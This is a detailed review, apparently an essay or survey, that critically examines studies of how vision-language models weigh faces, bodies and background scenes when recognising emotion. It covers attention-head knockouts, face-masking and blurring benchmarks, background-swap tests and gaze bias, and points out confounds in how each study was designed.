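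Masking the top 20 heads, around 2% of the total, lowered accuracy sharply in all eleven models tested, by up to 80 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 86.0% with 20 random heads masked and 7.5% with the top 20 masked. The model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. Masking the localization heads lowered accuracy less than masking the same number of retrieval heads.

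The same heads also mattered in tasks that didn't involve drawing boxes. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Test | All heads | 20 random heads masked | Top 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW (attributes such as colour) | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Spatial457 (spatial relations) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.7 |

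Kadir and Sonntag object that Park and colleagues used only one random set of heads, and that a drop in accuracy alone can't distinguish heads that carry the relevant evidence from heads that are important for everything. The first objection is weaker here than for steering, because results varied little between random sets in Kadir and Sonntag's own necessity tests. The second is harder to dismiss, although the models still produced valid coordinates, which suggests that they hadn't simply broken down.

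The two studies differ on how much a few heads matter. Kadir and Sonntag's top 20 heads scored only 0.015 to 0.036 on necessity, but their test asked the model what was in a single photograph, which required little searching. The studies also differ on how best to find the important heads. Park and colleagues found more influential heads by measuring attention from the answer, whereas in Kadir and Sonntag's main test, sets of heads chosen by attention from question tokens generally did better.

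Emotion recognition may fall on either side of this divide, depending on the image. A studio portrait contains one person, so there is little to find. In an everyday scene with several people, the model first has to locate the right person, and retrieval heads could be essential even if other heads process the expression. A bright face on an attention map might then mean that the model had found the person, while the evidence for the emotion came from elsewhere.

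### Averages over heads and tokens

The maps of Saim and colleagues average attention over all heads and all question tokens. Heads with concentrated attention produce the brightest spots in such an average, but the knockout tests give little reason to expect these heads to be the influential ones.

Sometimes an average does show what matters. In examples from Park and colleagues, a map averaged over all heads was bright at the correct object. A map made from only the 20 retrieval heads looked much the same, while one made from all the other heads had largely lost the bright spot. The average therefore mostly reflected those 20 heads, which happened to be ones the model needed. For emotion recognition, nobody has checked whether the model needs the heads that make mouths appear bright in attention maps.

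Wahba and colleagues measured the effect of selecting heads, using gradient maps instead of raw attention. On PASCAL VOC, maps from the selected heads overlapped with the named object by 36.6%, compared with 26.5% for maps from every head with a positive score. Deleting the parts of the image highlighted by the selected heads also had a larger effect on the word, with a deletion score of 2.21 compared with 1.76. The maps from all positive-scoring heads still contained useful information, since maps from random heads scored only 1.05.

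Averaging over tokens looks more defensible. In Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice test, the whole effect of blocking the image came from the question tokens, which Saim and colleagues included in their average. A map based only on the last token of the prompt would have used a position where blocking the image made no difference. But an average over the whole question can still hide which word's token took in information from the face, and the important positions may be different in Llama-3.2-11B, which neither study tested.

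### Interventions on emotion

The closest work on emotion in images is by Zhang and colleagues, who used pairs of emotional and neutral pictures to identify important heads in Qwen3-VL-4B. They also added the internal direction for an emotion to one layer at a time while the model processed a neutral picture. This changed the emotion in the model's descriptions mainly when they added the direction at layers 16 to 22, and most at layer 19. They conclude that emotional information from the image collects in the question tokens by the middle layers, and that later layers turn it into words. Kadir and Sonntag also found question tokens important in their test.

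Zhang and colleagues then doubled the chosen heads' attention scores between the question tokens and the image up to layer 19. In later layers, they doubled those heads' scores between each new word of the answer and the image. They also amplified a set of neurons associated with emotion. Together, these changes improved the model's results on MER-UniBench, a collection of emotion recognition tests.

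Doubling the scores before the softmax also doubles the differences between the image tokens' scores, so a head attends more to the parts of the image it already attended to most. If the chosen heads attend mostly to faces, the method would increase their attention to faces. The improvement would then suggest that more attention to faces helps on these tests, but Zhang and colleagues didn't separate faces from bodies.

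*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that, in three models that also process sound, the layers where emotion was easiest to detect in the model's vectors were not the ones where intervening worked best. So the face preference that Saim and colleagues saw in layers 13 to 28 doesn't show that those layers determine the answer. Other studies of emotion concern language models without images. For example, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) switched off single heads to see which ones drive emotional expression.

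No published study seems to have blocked a model's attention to the face and compared the effect with blocking the body. The experiment would be fairly simple on Llama-3.2-11B. A researcher could block attention to the tokens inside the face box in all eight cross-attention layers, measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls, and repeat this with an equal number of tokens on the body. The token that summarises the whole image would need a separate condition, because it may contain information about the face.

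Another useful test is to cover the face in the photograph and compare the result with that of this knockout. Covering the face removes its information from every token, while the knockout leaves any information about the face that the encoder has spread to other tokens. Suppose covering a smiling face halves the probability of "happiness", but blocking the face tokens hardly changes it. If a cover of the same size elsewhere on the person has little effect, the model was probably getting information about the smile from tokens outside the face.

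## What happens to emotion recognition when faces are covered

Covering a face in a photograph is cruder than blocking the model's attention to it, but it works on any model, including closed ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Saim and colleagues tested three models on everyday photographs with the faces visible and then covered. They expected a model that relies heavily on faces to lose a lot of its score, and a more "body-aware" one to lose less.

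### Covers and prompts

The team set the face detector, YuNet, to a confidence threshold of 0.5 and covered up to 20 faces per picture with flat-coloured boxes. They covered whole faces because many people in HECO and EMOTIC are far away or turned to the side, so software can't reliably find just their eyes or mouths.

They used two prompts. The plain prompt asks only for one of the seven emotion labels. The structured prompt, which they call ELENA, first defines an embodied emotion as a movement or bodily response that is caused by an emotion and serves only to express it. Before choosing a label, the model then has to describe the visible body parts, describe sensations inside the body, write a one-line story that names a body part and includes the setting, and list the body parts involved.

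The table gives macro F1. BESST has no scores for visible faces because its photographs show people whose faces were already covered.

| Dataset | Model | Plain, visible | Plain, covered | Structured, visible | Structured, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECO | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| HECO | Llama-3.2-11B | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| HECO | Gemma-3-12B | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
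| EMOTIC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.6 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| EMOTIC | Llama-3.2-11B | 23.3 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| EMOTIC | Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.8 |
| BESST | Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 51.9 | – | 52.7 |
| BESST | Llama-3.2-11B | – | 22.2 | – | 37.8 |
| BESST | Gemma-3-12B | – | 32.3 | – | 41.6 |

### A loss that depends on the wording

With the plain prompt, covering the faces lowered the models' scores by 12 to 16 points on HECO and 6 to 13 on EMOTIC. With the structured prompt, scores fell by 3 to 7 points on HECO and 1 to 3 on EMOTIC.

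With the plain prompt, the three models had low average recall when faces were covered. A model that ignores the picture and guesses among seven labels has an average recall of one seventh, or 14.3%, however it distributes its guesses. On covered HECO photographs, the models had 17.7% to 19.2%, down from 26.6% to 31.7% with visible faces. On covered EMOTIC photographs, they had 15.9% to 17.8%, barely better than guessing.

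When faces in HECO photographs were covered, Gemini's recall rose from 19.2% with the plain prompt to 34.7% with the structured prompt. That is higher than its 31.7% with visible faces and the structured prompt, although its precision was lower. The structured prompt also helped much more when faces were covered (by 8 to 15 points of macro F1 on HECO) than when they were visible (by 4 points at most). Since the images stayed the same when the prompt changed, the models evidently had some ability to use evidence other than the face, but often failed to use it with the plain prompt.

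Llama-3.2-11B, the model that produced the attention maps, recovered less than the others on HECO. It lost only 0.8 points on EMOTIC, but it had started only slightly above guessing. Its recall fell from 21.0% to 17.5%, which removed about half of that margin.

### Other things the structured prompt changes

The structured prompt directs the model to the body, but it also makes the model write several sentences before it answers, which may help regardless of what the sentences are about. Saim and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks for an equally long description without mentioning bodies, which would have been a fairer comparison.

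The required story must also include the setting, and the team noticed that their models wrote more about the surroundings when the faces were covered. Some of the recovered score may therefore come from details such as a birthday cake or a football pitch rather than from people's posture.

*Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition* (2025), a similar study, has the same problem. It started with a prompt about facial muscles, then added the setting, and then body language. It reports that these additions improved Qwen2-VL's results, with an accuracy of 41.07% for the prompt that combined all three. But it added body language only to a prompt that already mentioned the setting, and the pictures still contained all the cues.

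### The covered photographs came with different instructions

Saim and colleagues write that they kept the prompts the same for covered pictures, apart from an instruction not to focus on the face or the masked region. The plain prompt for covered pictures goes further, with an instruction to classify emotions "apart from masked areas" and to ignore anyone whose face is not masked. The code repository by cincynlp also lists a modified prompt for these pictures.

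A model could take the first of these instructions to mean that it should ignore the masked person altogether. If YuNet misses the face of the person whose emotion the model is supposed to identify, the second instruction tells the model to ignore that person.

An EMOTIC photograph of a snowboarder jumping over an obstacle suggests that such confusion happens. With the generic prompt, the model answered "neutral" and described a partly visible person "without a bounded face" who was probably watching. It described the jump when given the structured prompt and answered "happiness", which matches the label.

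The losses of 12 to 16 points on HECO with the plain prompt therefore combine the effects of hiding the face and changing the instructions. The team could have separated these effects by using the same wording for both versions, such as "Some faces may be covered."

Even small requirements in a prompt can greatly affect how well a model appears to perform. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 generated portraits on which vision-language models had seemed hardly better than guessing. The benchmark's prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face. With a prompt that dropped this requirement, a model's agreement with the experts' ratings was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.20 between pairs of experts.

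### Photographs with little else to go on

Some of the loss in performance comes from the photographs themselves. Saim and colleagues found that in many HECO and EMOTIC pictures, the face fills the centre and hardly any of the body is visible. Covering the face in these pictures leaves too little information for any observer to identify the emotion.

Suppose 60 of 100 angry people are recognisable from their faces, and 20 of those 60 also from their bodies. A model that uses all the evidence would recognise 60 with the faces visible and 20 with the faces covered. Its recall for anger would drop by 40 points even though it does not over-rely on faces. To measure over-reliance, the team would have needed to pick out the 20 photographs in which posture also reveals anger and count how many the model still got right with the faces covered.

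The models answered "neutral" more often when the faces were covered, which lowered recall for the other six emotions. The team explains this as a fallback for uncertain cases. But "neutral" may be the most sensible of the seven labels for a picture that shows only shoulders and a covered head. An eighth option, "cannot tell", would have separated a lack of evidence from a judgement that the person is calm.

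YuNet also left some faces uncovered, mainly in crowds where people were turned away, which would make the models look less dependent on faces than they are. The choice of labels for EMOTIC probably makes them look more dependent. The team decided whose emotion counted by matching the dataset's body boxes with the boxes around covered faces. This would have tended to select people whose faces a detector could find and leave out people who show an emotion with their backs to the camera.

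HECO has about two labelled people per picture, but the model gives a single label for the most noticeable person. If covering faces changes who is most noticeable, the label can change even though the model would classify each person's emotion as before.

EMOTIC's categories don't fit neatly into seven emotions. The team counted "engagement" as happiness, "confidence" as neutral, and "fatigue" and "yearning" as sadness. Under this scheme, a cyclist concentrating on the road would be labeled happy, and a model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong. Some labels also describe the situation more than the person, such as "sad" for someone standing alone in the rain with an ordinary posture. Such labels lower scores whether faces are visible or covered, so they affect the overall scores more than the drop caused by covering faces. But they make EMOTIC a poor test of whether a model can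 recognize emotion from a person's body.

### BESST

The Bochum Emotional Stimulus Set (BESST) avoids most of these problems. Its studio photographs show one person at a time, with the body clearly visible and few background cues to the emotion. The set includes 565 frontal views and 564 with the body turned away.

Llama-3.2-11B scored 37.8 with the structured prompt, and its average recall was 44.9%, about three times what guessing would give. This is the study's best evidence that the model can use bodies, since the images showed neither a face nor an informative scene. The larger Llama-3.2-90B scored 49.3, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 42.4 and Janus-Pro-7B 28.7.

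Gemini scored 51.9 on BESST with the plain prompt and 52.7 with the structured one, so the structured prompt hardly helped it read posed bodies. On covered HECO photographs, the structured prompt raised its score by 14.6 points. The scores fit two explanations. HECO's bodies may be less expressive, with Gemini using subtle cues only when prompted to. Or the main problem with the plain prompt may be that it left unclear whom to judge, which would hardly matter in BESST, where each picture shows one person.

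Saim and colleagues also tried a two-step version on BESST, which first described the picture and then chose the emotion from the description alone. It scored 51.0, nearly as high as the one-step version's 52.7, so the written description preserved most of the usable information about the body.

BESST can't show how much the models lose without faces, because it has no version with the same people's faces visible. It also can't show that the models would use the body if a face were present. A model might infer emotion well from posture alone but ignore posture when it can also see a smile. BESST's posed emotions are probably clearer than those in everyday photographs, so models may score higher on it than they would on ordinary bodies.

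### Blurred faces in video

*Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, November 2026) introduced MIME, a benchmark of 2,000 video clips from social media and four existing datasets. Most clips are about three seconds long. They cover the same seven emotions as the photographs, in nearly equal numbers.

Every clip belongs to one of seven subsets. One subset has nothing missing. The others have a light blur that removes the details of the main person's face, a heavy blur that makes the face unrecognisable, no sound, no picture, or either blur with no sound. The table gives F1 for each subset, weighted by the number of clips per emotion, and the overall F1 in the last row.

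| What is missing | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Doubao Seed 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.8 | 48.1 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 24.1 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| Facial detail | 49.8 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 46.8 | 22.8 | 16.5 | 19.7 |
| Whole face | 50.1 | 45.6 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 34.7 | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Sound | 51.3 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
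| Facial detail and sound | 37.3 | 38.0 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Whole face and sound | 47.3 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| Picture | 42.8 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 47.3 | 42.3 |
| All clips | 46.6 | 45.3 | 42.6 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 26.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash has the best overall score, 46.61. Oddly, without sound, all seven models scored 10 to 20 points higher with the heavy blur than with the light one. Six also scored higher with the heavy blur and no sound than with everything intact, some by a wide margin, and the seventh scored only half a point lower.

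This is because the subsets contain different clips. Jia and colleagues keep them in separate folders, and the average clip length ranges from 2.4 seconds in one subset to 3.7 in another. The reported accuracies also suggest that the clips differ. In the subset with the light blur and sound, three models had accuracies of 25.95%, 24.68% and 20.89%, which match 41, 39 and 33 correct answers out of 158. The same arithmetic gives about 400 clips each for the subset with nothing missing, the one without sound and the one without a picture, and 241, 208 and 192 for the other three. The total is almost exactly 2,000, so each clip apparently occurs only once.

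The way the researchers chose the clips further weakens the comparison. For every subset with something missing, they gave a language model a written list of the remaining cues and asked it to infer the emotion. They discarded the clip if the model was wrong, but they didn't apply this filter to the intact clips. The clips with something missing therefore all had enough remaining evidence for at least one model to infer the emotion, while the intact clips could be of any difficulty. The cue lists also came from a model that had been given the correct emotion and had to look for evidence of it.

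So subtracting one row of the table from another doesn't measure how much the missing information helped. Jia and colleagues conclude from such a comparison that sound compensates for a lightly blurred face, citing Qwen3.5-27B's scores of 46.8 with sound and 30.8 without it. But with the heavy blur, the same comparison would imply that removing the sound helps six of the seven models.

### Whether the body and scene compensate

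Jia and colleagues report as their main finding that body language and the scene act as "critical compensatory mechanisms" when the face is degraded. Their results on the subset of clips with heavy blur and no sound give this some support. Four of the models answered 46% to 50% of these clips correctly, compared with about 14% expected from guessing, though they can't have relied much on the face or the voice.

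But the filter had removed clips in which the remaining cues weren't enough, so the benchmark can't show how often they are enough in ordinary video. MIME also has no subset in which the face is visible but the body or the scene is missing, and it never separates the body from the scene.

What people say is a third source of information. An example on the project page is a subtitled video of a woman with a heavily blurred face standing in a kitchen. The reasoning of both Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5 mini included references to the subtitles. Muting a clip doesn't remove words that appear on the screen. The three small GPT models did best on the subset without any picture, so they probably got a lot of information from what people said.

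Jia and colleagues also had each model describe the cues it perceived and explain how they led to the emotion. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, graded the texts from 0 to 10. Scores ranged from 5.41 to 6.70 for perceiving cues and from 3.97 to 5.32 for inferring emotion from them. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 6.54 and 5.24. The researchers conclude that models can detect the cues in a damaged clip but are much worse at reasoning from them.

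The gap is between 1.3 and 1.5 points for every model, from the best to the worst. If it measured a weakness in reasoning, we might expect it to vary more between models. The judge may grade inferences more strictly than descriptions, so a 6 for an inference may not mean the same as a 6 for a description.

Three human experts checked 173 samples, and their grades agreed closely with the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But in the kitchen example, Qwen3.5-Plus, which was also the judge, gave its own reasoning 7.67 out of 10, even though the judge's instructions were to penalise invented details. It had inferred happiness partly from a "visible upward curve of the mouth", although the reference description mentions only a heavily blurred face.

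### Conditions that are still missing

Neither study covered the body and left the face visible, so we can't tell whether the models depend more on faces than on bodies. If covering the body on HECO lowered Gemini's score from 30.6 to 28, the face would clearly matter more. If it lowered the score to 17, as covering the face did, the model would depend on both about equally. A body is usually much larger than a face, so the experimenter would also have to compare covers of equal size.

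Placing a box of the same size elsewhere in the photograph would show how much harm the box itself does. Without this control, we can't attribute the whole loss to missing facial information. Even marks that hide nothing important can do harm. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that several ways of guiding models to the relevant parts of a video failed, including red circles on faces, and argues that such marks make an image unlike those the vision encoder learned from. An opaque rectangle over every face in a group photograph could have a similar effect.

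The background needs its own condition too. If it stays in the picture, a good score on covered faces shows only that the model can use something other than the face. Saim and colleagues point out that the surroundings can also mislead a model, as when other people in a crowded picture have different emotions.

No published study seems to have removed the face, the body and the background in turn from the same pictures and tested a vision-language model on all versions. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, a study of human observers, comes closer. It used 4,057 frames from 35 videos, and each observer saw only one version of them, with the person blurred out, with the scene blurred out, or unedited. Adding a version with only the face and another with only the body would provide the images needed to run the missing test on a vision-language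 model.

Video with blurred faces is a partial substitute. *DEEMO* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used post-match interviews with athletes, with their faces blurred and voices altered. The researchers' model received the blurred video, altered sound and transcript together, and distinguished positive from negative emotions with 74.49% accuracy, compared with 60% for always answering "positive". The transcript may account for much of the difference, because GPT-4o drafted the labels from transcripts before people reviewed them. The study also had no version with visible faces, so it can't show how much blurring reduced accuracy.

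Models given only a moving skeleton have no face or background to rely on, and researchers have tested them by removing parts of the skeleton one at a time. *Learning Emotion from Motion* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 32.3 with the whole skeleton, 5.8 without the arms, 15.6 without the legs, 28.1 without the head and 30.6 without the torso. These results might suggest that the arms convey most of the emotion.

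*Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026) reports that replacing any region of the skeleton with zeros caused a large drop in performance. The study does not use these drops to rank the regions, because the model had learned to depend on a complete body. A separate model that used only the upper body came within about two points of the full model's macro F1. A large drop after removing a region can therefore mean that the model handles incomplete input badly, even when the rest of the body contains nearly all the information. The same could be true of a photograph with a box over the face, so a masking study should also test each region alone.

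Human scores on the same covered pictures would show how much of the loss is unavoidable. In *The language of gait*, everyone recognised happiness in one video of a person walking when the face was visible, but only 66% did when it was blurred.

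## What happens when the background or facial details change

Covering a face removes evidence. Some researchers have instead changed the background while keeping the person intact, or compared faces that differ in one detail. These tests can reveal an error that masking misses, because a model can rely more on the face than on the body and still base its answer on the scene when the scene conflicts with both.

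### The same pose in front of five landscapes

In *Mitigating Context Bias in Vision–Language Models via Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, Popescu, Florea and Florea (2025) cut people out of photographs and pasted them onto unrelated landscapes. They took the people from EMOTIC and from BEAST, a set of 254 photographs in which 46 actors express anger, fear, happiness or sadness with the whole body. The faces in BEAST are blurred and the backgrounds are empty. Observers choosing among the four emotions were right 92.5% of the time, so the postures are clear.

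The team put each BEAST actor in front of five landscapes and asked Gemini to name the emotion. They counted a pose as consistent only if all five answers agreed. With a simple prompt, 18 of the 254 poses were consistent and 236 (93%) were not. With a prompt that told Gemini to ignore the background if the picture was edited, 26 were consistent and 228 (90%) were not. The abstract reports the 93% figure for models "explicitly instructed to focus on the person", but it comes from the simple prompt.

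Popescu and colleagues didn't subtract the variation between runs on the same picture. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so Gemini might have given different answers to five identical images. If a model gives its most common answer for a pose with probability p, whatever the background, the chance that all five answers agree is about p⁵.

| Probability of the favourite answer | Poses with varying answers |
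|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 92% |

A model that ignored the background could therefore produce nearly the published result if it gave its most common answer only 60% of the time. Gemini's answers probably vary less than that on clear poses, but these numbers don't show how much less. Asking it about the same composite five times would have provided a baseline. Popescu and colleagues themselves attribute the difference between 93% and 90% to natural variation.

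### Scenes that match or contradict the posture

Another of their BEAST tests gives better evidence that the scene matters. Accuracy was 90% when the background fitted the actor's emotion, but 55.13% when it contradicted the emotion (63.72% with the prompt about edited pictures). Random variation between runs would affect both kinds of background, so it can't easily explain the 35-point gap. However, Gemini only described each picture, and a separate text classifier trained by the team picked the emotion from the description.

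They also give no score for Gemini on the original BEAST photographs, which have empty backgrounds. Without that score, the gap could mean that contradictory scenes misled the model, that matching scenes gave it the answer, or some of both. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Gemini's Flash 2 model recognised about 80% of positive bodily gestures but only 51% of negative ones. Three of BEAST's four emotions are negative, so a model with those rates would score about 58% on it. If Gemini reads BEAST's postures about that well, the contradictory scenes lowered its score only a little, and the matching scenes account for much of the 90%. This is a rough guess, because the gestures in the two studies differ.

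It would also help to know how often the wrong answers matched the mood of the background. If the model labels an angry man in front of a sunny meadow "happy", the scene has probably overridden his posture. If it labels him "fearful", it may have misread his arms.

### Face, body and scene

The BEAST composites test posture against scene and contain no readable face, so they can't show whether a model prefers faces. Popescu and colleagues also ran two smaller tests in which the face was visible.

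| Pictures | Face | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 EMOTIC photographs | Visible | Person alone, or person with scene | 51.13% alone, 62.05% with scene |
| BEAST composites | Blurred | Scene fits the posture, or contradicts it | 90% fitting, 55.13% contradicting |
| 15 generated pictures | Visible | Scene always contradicts the person | 100% |

For the generated pictures, the researchers gave the image generator DALL-E prompts such as "Ecstatic woman at a funeral". Gemini described the person's emotion correctly every time. From all these tests, the researchers conclude that vision-language models prioritize the face, then the background, then the posture.

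That ranking is compatible with Saim and colleagues' claim that Llama-3.2-11B neglects the body, and with the suspicion that models rely on the setting when a face is covered.

The evidence for putting the face first is thin, though. A model that is right 80% of the time would still get all 15 right about once in 28 attempts. Popescu and colleagues note that the generated people have very expressive faces, and a crying child usually has a crying child's posture too. The generated pictures therefore differ from the BEAST composites in much more than how visible the face is.

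None of these studies settles the order, because none showed the same person in the same contradictory scene with the face visible and then blurred. They also didn't put a happy face on a frightened body, which would directly test the face against the body.

### Why ordinary benchmarks reward the scene

A model that relies on the background can do well on everyday photographs, because the background usually fits the emotion. EMOTIC's labels also reflect the scene, so part of Gemini's 11-point gain from being shown the scene is presumably legitimate.

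In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) tried to reduce such dependence in a classifier they trained on EMOTIC. A small image network processes a crop of the person, and the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, processes the full picture. The classifier combines the two results to score 26 emotions. It is not a vision-language model because it can't answer in text.

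Abbas and colleagues measured performance with mean average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks people who have a label above people who don't. The plain version scored 34.52%. Adding a simplified module meant to correct for context bias gave 34.04%, and subtracting an estimate of that bias gave 34.42%. They suggest that the corrections may have removed some of the signal the classifier needed. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

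The result is what one would expect if using the scene helps on EMOTIC, but the experiment can't show how much each part contributes, because the crop of the person includes the face, the full picture includes the person, and the researchers never tested either part alone.

### How much weight a face deserves

To call a model's dependence on the face or the scene excessive, one needs some idea of the right amount. Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, start from a psychological theory in which people judge the face and the situation separately and then combine the two:

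P(e | face, situation) ∝ P(e | face) · P(e | situation) / P(e)

Here e is an emotion and P(e) is how common it is. Han and Gratch add a weight w that depends on how expressive the face is:

P(e | face, situation) ∝ P(e | face)ʷ · P(e | situation)¹⁻ʷ / P(e)

Suppose happiness and sadness are the only options and are equally common. The probability of happiness is 0.8 given the face alone and 0.3 given the situation alone. With w = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.57. With w = 1, the situation has no effect and the probability is 0.8.

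One study compared the influence of the face and the situation using 100 short videos of people who had just learned the outcome of a round in a game. Each player could offer to split a pot of lottery tickets or try to steal all of it. Some annotators saw only the face, some read only a description of the outcome, and some were given both. For the most expressive third of the faces, 82% of the judgements based on both were closer to the face-only judgements than to the description-only ones. For the least expressive third, the face and the situation had about equal influence.

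Han and Gratch then gave GPT-4o-mini four frames from each video and compared its emotion ratings with those of people who knew the outcome. The correlation was 0.511 when the model was given only the face and 0.600 when it was also given the outcome. It rose to 0.661 when the prompt included a score for the face's expressiveness and an instruction to weight the face accordingly.

This study presented the situation as a written game result rather than a background, and the game produced many smiles. Still, the weights suggest that relying heavily on the face may be reasonable when it shows a broad grin but would not be when it is blank. A score averaged over all photographs does not separate these cases.

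### Visible teeth

A model may also rely on a crude facial cue, such as whether teeth are visible. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos et al., 2025) tested ten vision-language models on 3,500 faces from the AffectNet dataset, 500 for each of seven emotions. An annotator marked whether each face showed teeth. The latest version (November 2025) reports "consistent drops in performance" when the teeth aren't visible.

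In their June preprint, the best model (GPT-4o in the text, but GPT-4o-mini in an appendix table) had an average recall of 56% on faces with visible teeth and 45% on the others. Recall also fell from 46% to 39% for ViT-FER, a classifier built for facial expressions, so the pattern isn't limited to vision-language models. SmolVLM, a small model, did relatively better on faces without visible teeth.

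Teeth are a useful clue to happiness in this dataset, where 378 of the 500 happy faces show them, compared with 112 of the 500 neutral ones. A program that answered "happiness" whenever it detected teeth and "neutral" otherwise would have an average recall of 22%, well above the 14% expected from guessing. But it would label 329 frightened faces and 196 angry ones as happy, because people bare their teeth when they scream or snarl.

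A good reader of faces would use the eyes, the brows and the shape of the mouth to tell a grin from a grimace. In the benchmark that Hallmen re-examined, four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, from 0 for absent to 7 for maximal, and a model couldn't match those ratings by detecting teeth. But a good reader and a crude program that only detects teeth both depend entirely on the face, so a masking experiment would make them look equally biased toward it. An attention map might well highlight the mouth for both.

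The drop from 56% to 45% doesn't establish that GPT-4o works like the crude program, because the two groups contain different photographs. Average recall corrects for the different numbers of happy or angry faces in each group, but not for how strongly the people express the emotion. Someone shouting with rage is easier to recognise as angry than someone pressing their lips together, whether or not the model relies on teeth. The researchers could have tested whether it does by editing the teeth out of a photograph and leaving the rest of the face unchanged.

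GPT-4o also got a different prompt from the other models. It had to report facial features as well as the emotion, and the example answer in its prompt paired "Happiness" with visible teeth. This could have encouraged the shortcut the study was looking for, so GPT-4o's drop isn't strictly comparable with the other models' drops.

### A red circle around the face

If models did badly because they paid too little attention to the face, marking the face should help. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, the researchers drew red circles on the faces in videos and asked Qwen2.5-VL to choose among 11 emotions, with 45 test clips for each. The table uses the same macro measures as the masking studies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

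| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 0.2849 | 0.2727 | 0.2449 |
| Red circle on the face | 0.3168 | 0.2772 | 0.2385 |
| Heat map of facial motion | 0.3214 | 0.2788 | 0.2324 |
| Heat map of motion in eyes and lips | 0.3733 | 0.2727 | 0.2297 |
| Arrows showing motion | 0.3563 | 0.2103 | 0.1792 |

F1 fell slightly with the circle, although precision and recall both rose. This can happen because the researchers compute F1 for each emotion before averaging. The rise in recall amounts to about two more correct clips out of 495, so the circle probably made no difference.

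The researchers attribute the harm to the unfamiliar marks, but Qwen2.5-VL may already have been using the face, in which case pointing to it wouldn't help. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and testing a circle around the hands or torso would have helped. Marks don't always make results worse. *Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition* reports better results after drawing numbers, facial landmarks and muscle movements on the faces. But it combined these marks with a prompt that guided the model through them, so the improvement may have come from the text.

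### Training data or architecture

Saim and colleagues interpret their results as a "critical gap in current vision-language model architectures". Some of the best evidence for a different cause comes from research on gaze. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) photographed a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects. In some of the 1,360 pictures, the person's head pointed at the same object as their eyes. In others, the person moved only their eyes.

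In a pilot with similar photographs, people identified the object the person in the photograph was looking at 89% of the time, compared with about 42% for guessing. Of 111 vision-language models, 94 did no better than guessing. In the main study, with the head in a natural position and four objects on the table, GPT-5.2 was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the head and eyes pointed at different objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of the head more often than the one the eyes were on.

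The gaze researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. GPT-5.2 scored about 39% on a sample of the photographs at 448×448 pixels, the size people had seen, and did no better at 1024×1024. Telling the models how to solve the task hardly helped. They suspect the training data is the cause, since pictures with clear eyes are rare and the head usually points where the eyes do.

To test this, they gave further training to GazeLLE, a vision model built to estimate gaze, using 70% of their own photographs.

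| Head and eyes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | 62.82% | 70.00% |
| Different objects | 15.65% | 34.15% |
| Natural position | 65.22% | 76.81% |

Accuracy more than doubled where the head was misleading, without any change to the architecture, so the existing design could learn to rely less on the head. But GazeLLE doesn't answer in text, and the researchers split the photographs at random, so the same few people and objects appeared in both training and testing. Accuracy also remained lowest where the head and eyes pointed in different directions. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say only that the bias is "likely" due to data.

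*VL4Gaze* (2025) adds evidence from models that do answer in text. After additional training on gaze examples, Qwen3-VL-8B outperformed all the commercial models in the comparison. Models with more than 70 billion parameters did poorly without that training, so size alone evidently didn't make up for the lack of it.

Neither gaze study tested emotion, so applying this to faces and bodies is an analogy. In both cases, a model can learn to depend on one clue if others rarely contradict it, and photographs of smiling people with frightened postures must be about as rare as sidelong glances. However, the gaze models neglected the eyes in favour of the larger head, whereas a model biased toward faces would neglect the larger body, which difficulty with small details can't explain.

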